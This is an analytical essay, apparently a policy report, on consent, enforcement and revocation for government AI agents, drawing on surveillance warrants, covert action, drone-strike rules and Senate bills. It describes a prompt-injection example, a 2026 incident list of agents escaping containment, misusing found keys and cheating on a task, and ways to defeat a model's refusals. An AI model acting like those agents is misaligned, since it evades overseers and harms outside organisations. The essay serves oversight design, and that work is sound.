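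In urgent cases a minister can issue a warrant at once, and a commissioner must decide on it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop and may have to destroy what it has collected. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that supports the commissioners, reports that 264 of 3,058 targeted interception warrants were urgent, as were 565 of 3,028 targeted hacking warrants. Nearly one hacking warrant in five therefore began before a judge had approved it.

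The office inspects how agencies use their warrants, and it carried out 393 inspections in 2024. It depends on the government for documents and money. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show certain documents to the chief commissioner, Brian Leveson, the first such refusal by any public authority. The foreign secretary released them only in September 2024, after Leveson challenged the decision. The office's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4 percent, and the office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

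### Covert action: notice instead of consent

American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. The president must approve it in a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies that will take part and cannot authorize anything that breaks the Constitution or a federal statute. In an emergency the president can decide orally, but someone must record the decision at the time and the written finding must follow within 48 hours.

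Congress receives notice of a covert action but does not vote on it. The president normally has to inform the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight people, who are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. The president can also delay the notice, but must later explain why.

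The law sets no end date for a finding. The president must notify Congress again when a covert action changes significantly, or when agencies plan a significant new undertaking under an existing finding. Since 2010 the law has listed factors for deciding what counts as significant, including whether the undertaking risks loss of life, needs wider authority, costs a lot, or would seriously damage diplomatic relations if it became known. These are sensible tests for when an AI system's plan has changed enough to need fresh consent, although the executive applies them to its own work.

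Legislators who object can ask questions, complain to the president or cut off money. This sometimes works. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the Bush administration scaled back a secret plan to influence Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, objected. But legislators can do little about a programme they have not heard of. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding for arms sales to Iran, in which he told the CIA director not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales from the press that November. An earlier finding was meant to approve a missile shipment retroactively. In 1991 Congress banned retroactive findings and required findings to be in writing.

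The CIA's detention programme shows how much a broad authorization can leave open. On 17 September 2001 George W. Bush authorized the agency to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans or were planning terrorist attacks. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2014 that the authorization did not mention interrogation. The CIA began waterboarding a prisoner in August 2002 and briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees that September. It did not brief most other members until September 2006, hours before Bush described the programme in public.

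The committee also found that at least 26 of the CIA's 119 known prisoners did not meet the standard in Bush's authorization, an error rate of at least 22 percent. The CIA disputed parts of the report but accepted that it had detained some people wrongly. The reported maximum error rate for NSA targeting is 0.18 percent, though the two figures measure very different things, and detention decisions in 2002 rested on poor intelligence. The systems also differ in how individual decisions are reviewed. Nobody outside the executive reviewed each CIA detention as it happened, while Section 702 requires a written reason for every target, and Justice Department lawyers check the NSA's reasons.

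### Drone strikes outside war zones

Presidents have written the rules for drone strikes themselves, so each new president can change them without a vote. Barack Obama's May 2013 guidance covered strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", which at first meant mainly strikes outside Afghanistan. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

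| Rules | Who approved the plan | Who approved the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | The president | The head of the operating agency if senior officials from all the agencies agreed; otherwise the president |
| Trump, 2017 | The president, country by country | Commanders or agency officials, within the plan |
| Biden, 2022 | The president | The president, for named people in most cases |
| Trump, 2025 | Not public | Reportedly commanders, with a wider choice of targets |

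Under the first three sets of rules, military commanders or agency officials normally decided when to fire. The 2013 guidance reserved the decision to strike an American for the president and sent any proposal outside the standard rules to the White House. The 2017 rules dropped the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat to Americans, which allowed strikes on lower-ranking fighters. In January 2021 Joe Biden began requiring White House approval for strikes as an interim measure, and in 2022 he restored most of the earlier limits. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given commanders more freedom again.

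A strike in January 2015 shows the difference between approving standards for strikes and approving a particular strike. It hit an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The government had watched the site for hundreds of hours without learning that the hostages were there. The White House said that Obama had not personally approved the operation, which officials had carried out under existing policy. Requiring his approval might not have prevented the deaths, because he would have seen the same intelligence.

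The rules also had exceptions, so who had to approve a strike depended on how officials classified it. In March 2017, months before his own rules were ready, Donald Trump designated parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Obama's guidance remained in force but no longer covered strikes there. Biden's rules exempted strikes that defended American and partner forces, and the military described many of its strikes in Somalia that way.

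US strikes in Somalia rose twice after approval rules were loosened, but it is unclear how many of the extra strikes the looser rules caused. US Africa Command announced about 15 strikes in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 63 in 2019. There were about ten in 2024 and, on a count by the think tank New America, more than 100 in 2025. Both increases are what one would expect if White House approval had been holding strikes back. However, presidents who loosen the rules also tend to want more strikes, and the fighting itself changed. In 2025, for example, Somali forces were fighting a major campaign against ISIS in the north.

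They are even less informative about civilian deaths. The US government estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015 killed between 64 and 116 civilians, while outside groups' estimates ranged from about 200 to 900. In 2019 Trump cancelled the order that required annual public figures. Without consistent investigations before and after each change, nobody can say with confidence whether higher-level approval made the average strike safer. Higher-level approval probably slowed strikes down, and the 2013 standards gave officials a reason to reject some of them.

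### What low refusal rates mean

People who call secret approval systems a rubber stamp usually cite their low refusal rates. In 2024, British commissioners considered 6,095 applications for targeted interception and hacking and refused nine, or about one in 677. They refused 13 applications of all kinds that year. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports similarly few refusals in earlier years.

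The American refusal rate depends on whether the count includes draft applications or only final ones. In 2025 the government filed 254 final applications for individual surveillance or search orders. The court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, according to a letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). But the government must first submit a draft, usually at least seven days earlier, and the court's comments may lead the government to change or withdraw the request. The courts' administrative office counts these drafts.

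| What the court did with the 257 drafts of 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

So the court changed or refused 39 percent of the drafts. Some of the changes may have been minor, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a court that signs whatever it receives. Part of the reported rise in denials may come from a change in counting method. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had denied 26 applications in full in 2017, against 21 in its whole earlier history. The 2017 figure counts drafts, while most of the earlier figures come from a time when the public statistics covered only final applications.

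British commissioners asked applicants for more information in 93 cases in 2024, and most of those applicants then supplied it or revised the request. That is a far lower rate of visible intervention than the American court's. The British applications may have been better, the commissioners may have been more easily satisfied, or IPCO may not count informal corrections.

Even when the counting is clear, a refusal rate cannot show how good the review is, because it also depends on the quality of the applications. The table shows how many bad applications the commissioners would have approved at different detection rates, assuming all nine British refusals were correct.

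| Share of bad applications caught | Bad applications submitted | Bad applications approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 81 |
| 1% | 900 | 891 |

All three rows produce the same refusal rate. Defenders of the system would say the first row is closest to the truth, because agency lawyers drop weak cases before anyone outside sees them. That is plausible, since officials who expect a judge to read an application have good reason to prepare it carefully. A reviewer can then improve applications without refusing many. But the rate would be just as low if applicants had learned what wording gets approved.

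Independent checks of applications that judges have already approved are better evidence, and in the United States their results have been mixed. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications, and the department later conceded that at least the last two orders had lacked a sufficient basis. The inspector general then looked at 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the inspector general found apparent errors in all of the other 25. The department concluded that only two of the errors were material and that neither invalidated an order.

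The judges in the Page case heard only from the government, and a careful reader can spot a weak argument more easily than a missing fact, so the case does not show that they were careless. Page's surveillance also had a judge's order for a named person, which is the level of approval that critics of Section 702 want. Keyholders for an AGI could have the same trouble noticing missing facts, so they would learn more about their own performance by re-investigating a sample of the requests they had approved than by counting refusals.

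### Approval that stops before the act

In all four systems, some or all of the final choices belong to the operators.

| System | Outside approval covers | Operators decide | Term | If the plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual US surveillance orders | Each target and the place or account to monitor | When to listen and what to read | 90 days to a year | A new target needs a new order |
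| Section 702 | Subjects and procedures | Each target and most searches | Up to a year | New subjects and procedures go to the court; new targets do not |
| UK targeted warrants | Named people or a described group | How to carry out the warrant | Six months | Officials can add people to a group warrant; the judge gets notice |
| UK bulk interception | Listed purposes | Most searches | Six months | A new purpose needs both approvals |
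| Covert action | Nothing, since Congress only receives notice | Methods and targets, within the president's finding | No limit | Congress gets fresh notice of significant changes |
| Drone strikes | Nothing, since the president sets the rules | The moment to fire and, under looser rules, the target | Until a president changes the rules | Changes outside the rules go to the White House |

The legal labels don't show how much approvers differ in independence. The president takes political responsibility for approving a covert action or a country plan for drone strikes, but also wants the operation to succeed. Congress can respond afterwards, which has some value. Neither arrangement lets a second keyholder refuse, so neither provides the joint consent that the network mandate requires.

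Section 702 shows that a government can require a written reason for each of several hundred thousand targets. In the network example, agents need to act on 500 new outside machines a day, or 182,500 a year, which is about half the number of Section 702 targets. The three keyholders could approve the rules for choosing the machines, have the agents record the evidence for each choice, and let independent auditors check every choice. At the NSA's highest reported error rate, about 330 choices a year would break the rules.

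Approving procedures and auditing the choices afterwards is a reasonable model when agents observe outside machines, but a poor one when they damage them. If an agency wrongly collects someone's email, it can delete the messages, although an analyst may already have read them. But if agents wrongly disable a hospital's server, an audit months later can't help the patients who needed treatment that day. Under the 180-day deadline for auditing FBI searches, the agents could take 36,000 hard-to-reverse actions before the first audit was due.

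The British rules on modifying warrants suggest a second limit. A mandate might require all three keyholders to approve an operation against 40 machines but let the operators add others that "belong to the same attack". At 500 new machines a day, the operators could add 90,000 in six months, and the keyholders would have approved fewer than one in 2,000 of the final targets. The mandate could let operators keep adding machines that agents only watch, but cap additions for anything more intrusive at, say, ten percent of the original list before the whole operation goes back to the keyholders.

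Classification needs its own rule, because the FBI's filters and Trump's designation of Somalia both moved actions outside the usual limits without changing the text of those limits. The keyholders should approve any change to the definitions that determine when consent is necessary, such as what counts as a search, an emergency or a government network. Otherwise the operators could comply fully with the mandate while steadily reducing the number of actions it covers.

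## Enforcing and revoking an authorization in software

With 2 million actions a day, only a computer can check each action against the network mandate before it happens. Somebody therefore has to turn the mandate's clauses into conditions that software can test, and put that software where the agents cannot bypass it.

Complete mediation, an old principle in computer security, requires a check on every attempt to use a protected resource. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply it whenever an agent calls a tool, meaning any outside program or service through which the agent reads or changes something. They argue that a broad permission at the start of a job is not enough, because an agent chooses its tools as it goes along.

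### One request from start to finish

Suppose an agent finds signs of an intruder on a payroll server at the finance ministry and wants to disconnect the server for six hours. The agent has no password for the network equipment, so it must send its request to a gate, a program that holds the passwords and passes on only permitted commands. The agent includes a credential with the request, which is a digitally signed record that identifies the agent, its job and the people it acts for. The credential expires after ten minutes. The gate then checks the request against the mandate.

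| Check | What the mandate permits | What the request contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | A valid signature, at most ten minutes old | Signed four minutes ago | Pass |
| Version | The model and tools in Annex C | A listed model | Pass |
| Place | Computers in Annex A | A listed payroll server | Pass |
| Means | Disconnection for up to 24 hours | Six hours | Pass |
| Evidence | A log entry linking the target to unauthorized access | An entry from the server's login record | Pass |
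| Budget | 100 computers disconnected at once | This would be the 63rd | Pass |
| Expiry | A 30-day term | Day 12 | Pass |

The gate sends the command and logs the request, the version of the mandate it used, the result of each check and the equipment's reply. If the agent had asked for 30 hours, the gate would have escalated the request to the keyholders. If the credential had expired, the gate would have refused the request, since the agent can get a new credential if its job is still active. The people who write the mandate have to decide which failed checks the gate escalates and which it refuses. If every failure went to the keyholders, one faulty agent could overwhelm them with requests.

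Most of these checks compare a name or a number with a list. For the evidence check, software can confirm that a log entry exists and is recent, but telling an intruder from an employee who forgot a password takes judgement. A second AI model could make that judgement, though it would sometimes be wrong.

Armesto and Kolb give a sample machine-readable mandate for their flight-booking agent. Besides the $200 limit on extra cost, it requires airline data less than 15 minutes old and logs kept for a year, names the document that takes precedence if company policy and the traveller's wishes conflict, and describes how to undo a booking. An empty field is easier to notice than a gap in a paragraph of prose, though they don't claim that this format removes ambiguity.

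A gate can also apply its own rules correctly and still let through something the mandate forbids. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records both limits, but the credential says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine, and would deliver the summary to anyone. They express the requirement as

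α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, E is everything those controls would let happen, α translates those effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy allows. Put simply, nothing the controls let through may fall outside the policy. A computer can check this mechanically if both sides use a simple enough formal language and the agents have no route around the controls. The network mandate would fail the test if the equipment accepted a general administrator password and the agents held it, because the 24-hour limit would then exist only on paper.

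### Conditions, thresholds and chains of authority

Armesto and Kolb write their delegation envelope of pre-approved actions as

D = {a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}.

The symbols stand for the conditions on meaning (σ), evidence (ε), method (π) and authority (ι), and an action a must meet all four. The paper sketches a proof that making any condition stricter cannot add actions to D, since an action that meets the stricter conditions also meets the looser ones. Keyholders could therefore approve an amendment that only tightens the mandate without re-examining everything it permits. The proof does not cover an amendment that also adds a tool, a role or a new kind of action, so keyholders would be wise to vote on cuts and additions separately.

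The rule that riskier actions need more confidence is demanding because the agent must be confident that all four conditions hold together. If it is 99 percent sure of each and the errors are independent, it is only about 96 percent sure of all four, which would satisfy a 90 percent threshold for disconnecting a computer. To reach 99.9 percent before deleting data, the agent would need to be about 99.975 percent sure of each condition, and probably no one could measure a model's confidence that finely. Armesto and Kolb offer definitions and hypotheses to test, but no experiment.

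A single envelope is also too simple once agents start handing work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat authority as a chain that must begin with a person. In their example Bob, who may read a folder, delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent opens a session in the engineering department, to which the folder belongs. The rule for reading the folder is then

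readers = people with access ∪ (agents in the right department ∩ agents in a chain from those people).

When the hour runs out or someone closes the session, the agent is no longer in the intersection and loses access at the next check, without anyone having to find and revoke a password.

An agent can pass part of its authority to a sub-agent but should never pass on all of it, a restriction security researchers call attenuation. Ibrahim and Li also allow a limit on the length of the chain, where zero forbids further delegation and one permits a single step. They prove that their rules for agents can be added to an organisation's existing permissions without changing people's access, and that agents gain access only through a valid chain. They also measured the extra computing time on large artificial sets of permissions. Whoever writes the policy must still decide what counts as "less"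 authority. Read-only access is plainly less than read-and-write access, but whether blocking 1,000 addresses is less than disconnecting one computer depends on the addresses and the computer.

Shrinking each agent's authority does not limit what the agents do in total. If an agent with a budget for disconnecting 100 computers creates ten sub-agents with the same budget, they can disconnect 1,000 computers without any of them exceeding its limit. Zhou and Zhang propose checking a shared budget and reserving part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can never both claim the last of it. Banks and airlines have long had software for this, but agents make it harder. An agent that gets no reply may rephrase its request, split it in two or switch tools, and the system may not recognise the second attempt as a repeat. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the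 main unsolved problems in the field.

Ibrahim and Li also include joint consent, in the form of approval by n of m people. Their basic rules cannot count approvals, so a separate trusted program counts them before the delegation takes effect. If each of three independent keyholders spots half of all bad requests, requiring all three to approve lets through one bad request in eight, while requiring any two lets through one in two. However, absences cause fewer delays when only two approvals are needed. If each keyholder answers within ten minutes 90 percent of the time, all three answer in time for 73 percent of requests, and at least two do so for 97 percent.

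### Standing permission and approval of one request

A gate that checks an n-of-m approval only once, when the delegation begins, enforces a standing authorization. Tomašev and colleagues propose a design, for others to build, that would grant standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, it would grant access "on a just-in-time basis", only for the duration of the task, and could require a person's approval.

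An agent's standing authorization can change after a specific action is approved but before it is carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and queued. Before the order goes out, the market becomes so turbulent that the tests behind the agent's trading limit no longer apply, and the system lowers the limit, even though nobody has edited a policy or changed the agent. A program that treats the queued order as already approved would still send it.

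Shajari's solution is to number each state of the agent's standing authority and stamp the current number on every approval. The order carries number 41, but lowering the limit raised the current number to 42, so the last gate before the market rejects the order. The agent may ask again under the new limit. In the network example, an agent might get approval at 11 p.m. to wipe a server at midnight. If the keyholders suspended all wiping at 11:30, the server's own gate would reject the command because its approval carried an old number.

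Shajari built a prototype and tested it in trading scenarios with a simulated broker, where it rejected the out-of-date orders. This shows that the idea works in one program under controlled conditions. The idea also depends on the system detecting the change. If nobody tells the software that the market has become volatile or that a backup has failed, the number stays at 41 and out-of-date orders can still go through.

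### Permitted operations for forbidden purposes

All these checks have a large gap, which is that they don't cover the purpose of an action. Permissions specify resources and operations, but the same operation on the same resource can serve very different ends. The network mandate lets agents read logs to find intruders. A minister's staff could have them read the mail server's logs to find out which officials have been writing to a journalist. The computer, the operation and the agent would all be on the approved lists, and the search would use very little of the budget.

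Adding a purpose field helps little, because the gate can check only that the field contains "intrusion". An AI model could compare each request with the stated task. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Task Shield that does this, but they point out that an action can be useful for a task without being permitted. A model that looks at one request at a time will also struggle with an order that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. Tomašev and colleagues warn that harmful intent often appears only when the results are combined. One agent could list the addresses in a log, another could match them to names, and a third could sort the names by department, and each would seem to be doing ordinary security work.

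Limits on where information may go are a better substitute, because software can often check where data is being sent but cannot determine why someone wants it. Some research systems label data when an agent reads it and keep the label attached through every later step, so that a gate can stop the data from reaching an unauthorized recipient. If the mail logs could go only to the network defence centre and the auditors, the minister's staff could still order the search, but they would have trouble getting the results. These limits do not prevent misuse inside the defence centre, and they work only if the labels survive every summary and every hand-over between agents.

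Outsiders can exploit the same gap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a line in a server log saying that the ambulance dispatch server is infected and needs disconnecting. An agent that obeys is using a genuine credential and a permitted method. Surapani and colleagues argue that this is a failure of authorization as much as of the model, because the agent treats a stranger's text as if it came from its real principals. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system record what each source may decide. The agents could then take facts about an attack from a log, but only a keyholder could widen the list of targets.

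### How often agents exceed their access

AI agents have repeatedly exceeded their access in 2026, sometimes by going around the controls. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups and used it to consult an outside chatbot, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. OpenAI also confirmed that agents had used developer keys they found online to access Census Bureau data. Another of its models published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. In June an agent got past the restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and the company told the authorities only in September. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

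In the Census Bureau case, a gate that checked only whether a key was valid would have let the agents in, because the keys were real. The gate must also tie the key to a particular agent and job, which is why the credential in the payroll example names both.

A list of incidents cannot show how often agents overreach because it omits the runs in which nothing went wrong. Testing can provide an estimate, but a government would need a very large test to rule out rare overreach. If agents take n test actions without exceeding their access, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 100,000 clean actions, the network agents might still overreach up to 60 times a day. Ruling out more than one case a day would take 6 million clean actions, or three days of the whole system's work.

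That calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) links the failures to persistence, since a model that keeps trying longer has more chances to do something unwanted. The company then built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. Agents that defend a network around the clock would also be persistent, so a clean record on short tasks would be weak evidence of how they would behave.

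### Stopping agents that are already running

A gate limits what agents do under a valid mandate, while revocation ends the mandate early. Consent to act could require all three keyholders, but an order to stop should probably require only one. If each keyholder can independently be reached within ten minutes 90 percent of the time, the chance of reaching at least one in that time is 99.9 percent. However, a single keyholder, or someone who has stolen a keyholder's login, could then switch off the country's defences. To limit this risk, the mandate could let one keyholder's order lapse after 24 hours unless a second confirms it, but keep hard-to-reverse actions suspended until all three agree to resume them.

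The order then has to reach 10,000 agents. If the gate checks only the expiry date on each credential, agents can keep acting until their credentials expire. With ten-minute credentials, they could take up to 13,900 more actions. If the gate also checks a central record before each action, the agents stop almost immediately, but this requires about 23 lookups a second and adds a component that can fail.

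OpenAI has built a system of this kind, Control Room, for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is part of the wider plan in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The delay can reach 35 seconds because stored copies of earlier permissions take that long to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

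The network agents take about 23 actions a second, so they would take some 810 in 35 seconds. About eight of those would involve outside systems. The expected number of hard-to-reverse actions is 0.08, so roughly one halt in 13 would come too late to prevent one. At ten times the normal pace, as in a major attack, the agents would take 8,100 actions in the same time, and at least one hard-to-reverse action would be more likely than not.

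Human delays and faults can make a halt take far longer than 35 seconds. During the September escape, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff needed roughly two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. In that time, the network agents would take about 208,000 actions, 21 of them hard to reverse. Rehearsing the halt and having someone check that the agents stop would probably do more good than designing the system to halt a few seconds faster.

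Control Room also stops the models if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is sensible for a laboratory, which loses some research time, but in a defence system it would let attackers disable the defenders by knocking out the halt system. The automatic "circuit breakers" that Tomašev and colleagues propose have the same weakness. They would cancel an agent's credentials, and those of every agent below it, as soon as its behaviour looked suspicious, so an attacker could shut down good agents by making them look suspicious. Simple software could keep existing blocks in place after a halt, so that stopping the agents does not reopen the network.

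In the chain design, removing one link cuts off every sub-agent below it, unless another chain leads to the same sub-agent. In VERA, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path remains. That makes sense in a company where two departments share an assistant. In the network example, though, an agent might also hold a delegation from the tax ministry and keep working after the keyholders thought they had stopped it, so they would need the power to cancel every path at once.

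What a halt achieves depends on how far each action has gone.

| State of the action | What revocation does |
|---|---|
| The agent has not asked yet | The gate refuses the request |
| Approved and waiting in a queue | The last gate refuses it, if that gate checks again |
| Sent to another machine, with no reply | The agent cannot retry, but the original command may have worked |
| Half finished | Stopping may leave things worse, such as 20 servers wiped and not reinstalled |
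| Finished and reversible | Nothing by itself; someone has to reconnect the computer |
| Data already disclosed | Nothing; the recipient has it |

The third row causes the most confusion in practice. Cancelling the agent's credential does not cancel a command that another machine has already accepted, and Zhou and Zhang note that somebody has to query that machine to find out what happened. Until the answer comes, the system should count the action as done, or the agents could spend the same budget twice. Similarly, if an agent has started an ordinary program that deletes files, the program can keep running after the model's output is halted. The halt therefore has to apply to the gates and the machines as well as the models.

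### Agents that refuse orders outside the mandate

Everything so far assumes that the people who run the gate want it to work. An operator with administrator rights could add the legislature's mail server to Annex A, raise the budget or turn the gate off. Law-following AI, which O'Keefe has argued for, is a safeguard for this case. The model is trained to refuse unlawful orders, even from the people entitled to direct it. Its refusals do not depend on the gate's lists, and it can take account of context that the lists leave out. For example, it might refuse to search the mail logs for a journalist's name because the task has little to do with intruders.

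By default, AI agents may question orders less than a government would want. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. They argue that in current models this range covers almost anything that does not trip a safety rule. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass a doubtful order along as "an unthinking router". They want agents to recognise when an order is formally acceptable but odd in its context, and then to question it or refer it to a person.

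The model would have to treat the network mandate as binding in addition to the law, because an order to probe a foreign server might be legal for the government and still fall outside what the three keyholders approved. It would also need an authentic copy signed by all three, so that an operator could not mislead it by describing a broader mandate.

There are serious objections to letting a model refuse orders on legal grounds. Law is often unclear, and a model that refuses whenever it has doubts could fail in the middle of an attack, a worry Judge Katsas raised about constrained military systems. It is also uncomfortable to have software overrule officials on a point of law. Much of this discomfort goes away if the model can only refuse, and takes no steps of its own against the operator. It would decline the order, log its reasons and notify the keyholders, who could approve the action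 within minutes if the model was wrong.

The objection that refusal can be defeated is harder to answer. An operator can split the order into harmless parts, feed the model false facts or keep rewording the request. Since the 10,000 agents are copies of one model, a wording that works on one will probably work on all, whereas 50,000 employees would each have to be persuaded. The operator could also replace the model with a more obedient one.

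The gate and the model's own law-following are therefore almost equally necessary, because each can catch forbidden orders that the other misses. Suppose the gate misses one forbidden order in ten and the model misses one in five. If the failures were independent, one forbidden order in 50 would get past both. But an operator who controls the gate and chooses the model can make both fail together. The version check prevents this only if the operator cannot edit Annex C, so the keyholders should hold the signing keys for the annexes, and someone outside the operator's chain of command should run the gate. The keyholders could also send the agents forbidden orders from time to time, without warning the operators, and count how many the agents carry out.

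## What published proposals for government AI would require

Software can enforce a mandate only after someone with authority has approved it. Several proposals published since 2025 specify who should approve mandates for government AI. Two of them have reached the US Senate as bills, but none is law. Most deal mainly with a government's initial deployment of a system, and much less with what the system does afterwards.

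### A separate statute for each deployment

Under the first part of the plan O'Keefe published in May 2026, Congress would designate certain areas of government as "Protected Use Cases" and prohibit agencies from using AI in them unless a statute explicitly permits it. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, where abuse could threaten the constitutional order and a remedy might come too late. He compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.

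To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the AI models, safeguards, test results, users, permitted and prohibited uses, and the changes the agency could make later. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill, which the president would sign or veto. The approval would cover only that deployment. Officials who wilfully deployed a system without approval, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

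Congress would approve two groups of systems in advance. One is narrow AI, which is unlikely to replace enough officials to matter. The other is systems in testing and development, because an agency cannot describe a system in detail until it has built and tried it. This second exemption creates an obvious loophole, since an agency could run a system on real cases and call it a trial. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent that.

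O'Keefe would let agencies maintain a system, improve its interface and strengthen its security without a new vote, but not adapt it to riskier uses. If every change needed a statute, 30 protected deployments that each changed their model four times a year would require Congress to pass 120 statutes a year. The proposal leaves open whether swapping in a newer model counts as maintenance. The new model might do the old job better and also do things that nobody had considered, so each statute should address model replacement explicitly.

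For especially risky systems, O'Keefe suggests sunset clauses, strict reporting requirements, and a rule that breaking any required safeguard voids the whole approval. That last rule would be hard to apply to a fast system. If the network agents broke a safeguard in one action in a million, they would do so twice a day, and the approval would probably be void within a day. Everyone who wanted to keep the system would have a reason to overlook small breaches. A better rule would void the approval for serious breaches, such as running an unapproved model or altering the logs, and suspend only the affected type of action for lesser ones. O'Keefe does not specify who would declare a breach, but the agency that committed it would be a poor choice.

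The objection he takes most seriously is that Congress may not be capable of the job. It is unpopular and gridlocked, and his proposal would require it to form detailed views on whether particular AI systems are safe. A polarised Congress might also deny the government useful tools. He replies that automating the executive branch without more aggressive oversight could only be disastrous, and that Congress already takes a close interest in large defence purchases. He also thinks judging one system is easier than writing rules for all of them. For example, no statute could define good character in an AI, but senators are used to assessing the character of a nominee.

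Congress would still need expert help. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared nonpartisan staff. The staff would check outside evaluations, run some of their own, and let members try prototypes in a secure setting. He admits these resources are unlikely to "wake Congress from its current slumber".

His reply addresses members' ignorance better than it addresses gridlock. Experts can tell members whether a test was sound, but they cannot stop members from holding up a deployment over something else, as happened when a dispute about a digital currency ban held up Section 702. Under a default ban, deadlock leaves the agency without its system. That seems right for AI prosecutors, which nobody needs urgently, but much less so for a system that already protects hospitals and is due for renewal. The ban also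 cannot guarantee narrow approvals, because one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later majority could approve a protected system for "any lawful use".

### The bills before the Senate

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on 17 March. It would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". It would also prohibit the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision.

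Under the bill, the defense secretary could waive only the rule on autonomous weapons, and would have to sign each waiver personally. A waiver could last up to a year, and the secretary could renew it for up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each waiver would need a written certification that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the weapon is no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job.

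Congress would receive notice within five days of a waiver to develop or field a weapon, or of a modification that substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures. These changes are good grounds for a fresh review because they include new uses of an old system as well as new software. But the notice arrives after the change, and Congress does not vote. To stop a renewal, it would have to pass a law that the president would probably veto.

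The certification also compares error rates, not the total number of mistakes. If human crews attack 20 targets a day and get 5 percent of them wrong, they make one mistake a day. A system with the same error rate would pass the test, even if it attacked 1,000 targets a day and made 50 mistakes.

Modern Action, a website that helps people contact legislators about bills, lists the bill's referral to the Armed Services Committee as its latest action.

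Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, is longer and comes closer to O'Keefe's plan. It would create two kinds of approval. The first covers "high-consequence" uses, which include support for lethal targeting and cyber operations likely to affect computers outside the department's control. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to find in writing that the department had completed steps such as realistic testing, a legal review and shutdown procedures. The armed services committees would get 15 days' notice before the first deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards. The notice covers a category of application, so a second system in the same category might not need a new notice.

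The second kind of approval comes directly from Congress. The bill would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for uses such as intercepting missiles. To field any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to send Congress a request explaining why the mission needs it and what limits would apply to where, when and against what it operates. Congress would then have to enact a joint resolution of approval, which would expire after three years. A committee could hold the resolution for only 20 days, the Senate could debate it for only ten hours, and nobody could amend it. Renewal would require the secretary to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits and Congress to pass another resolution.
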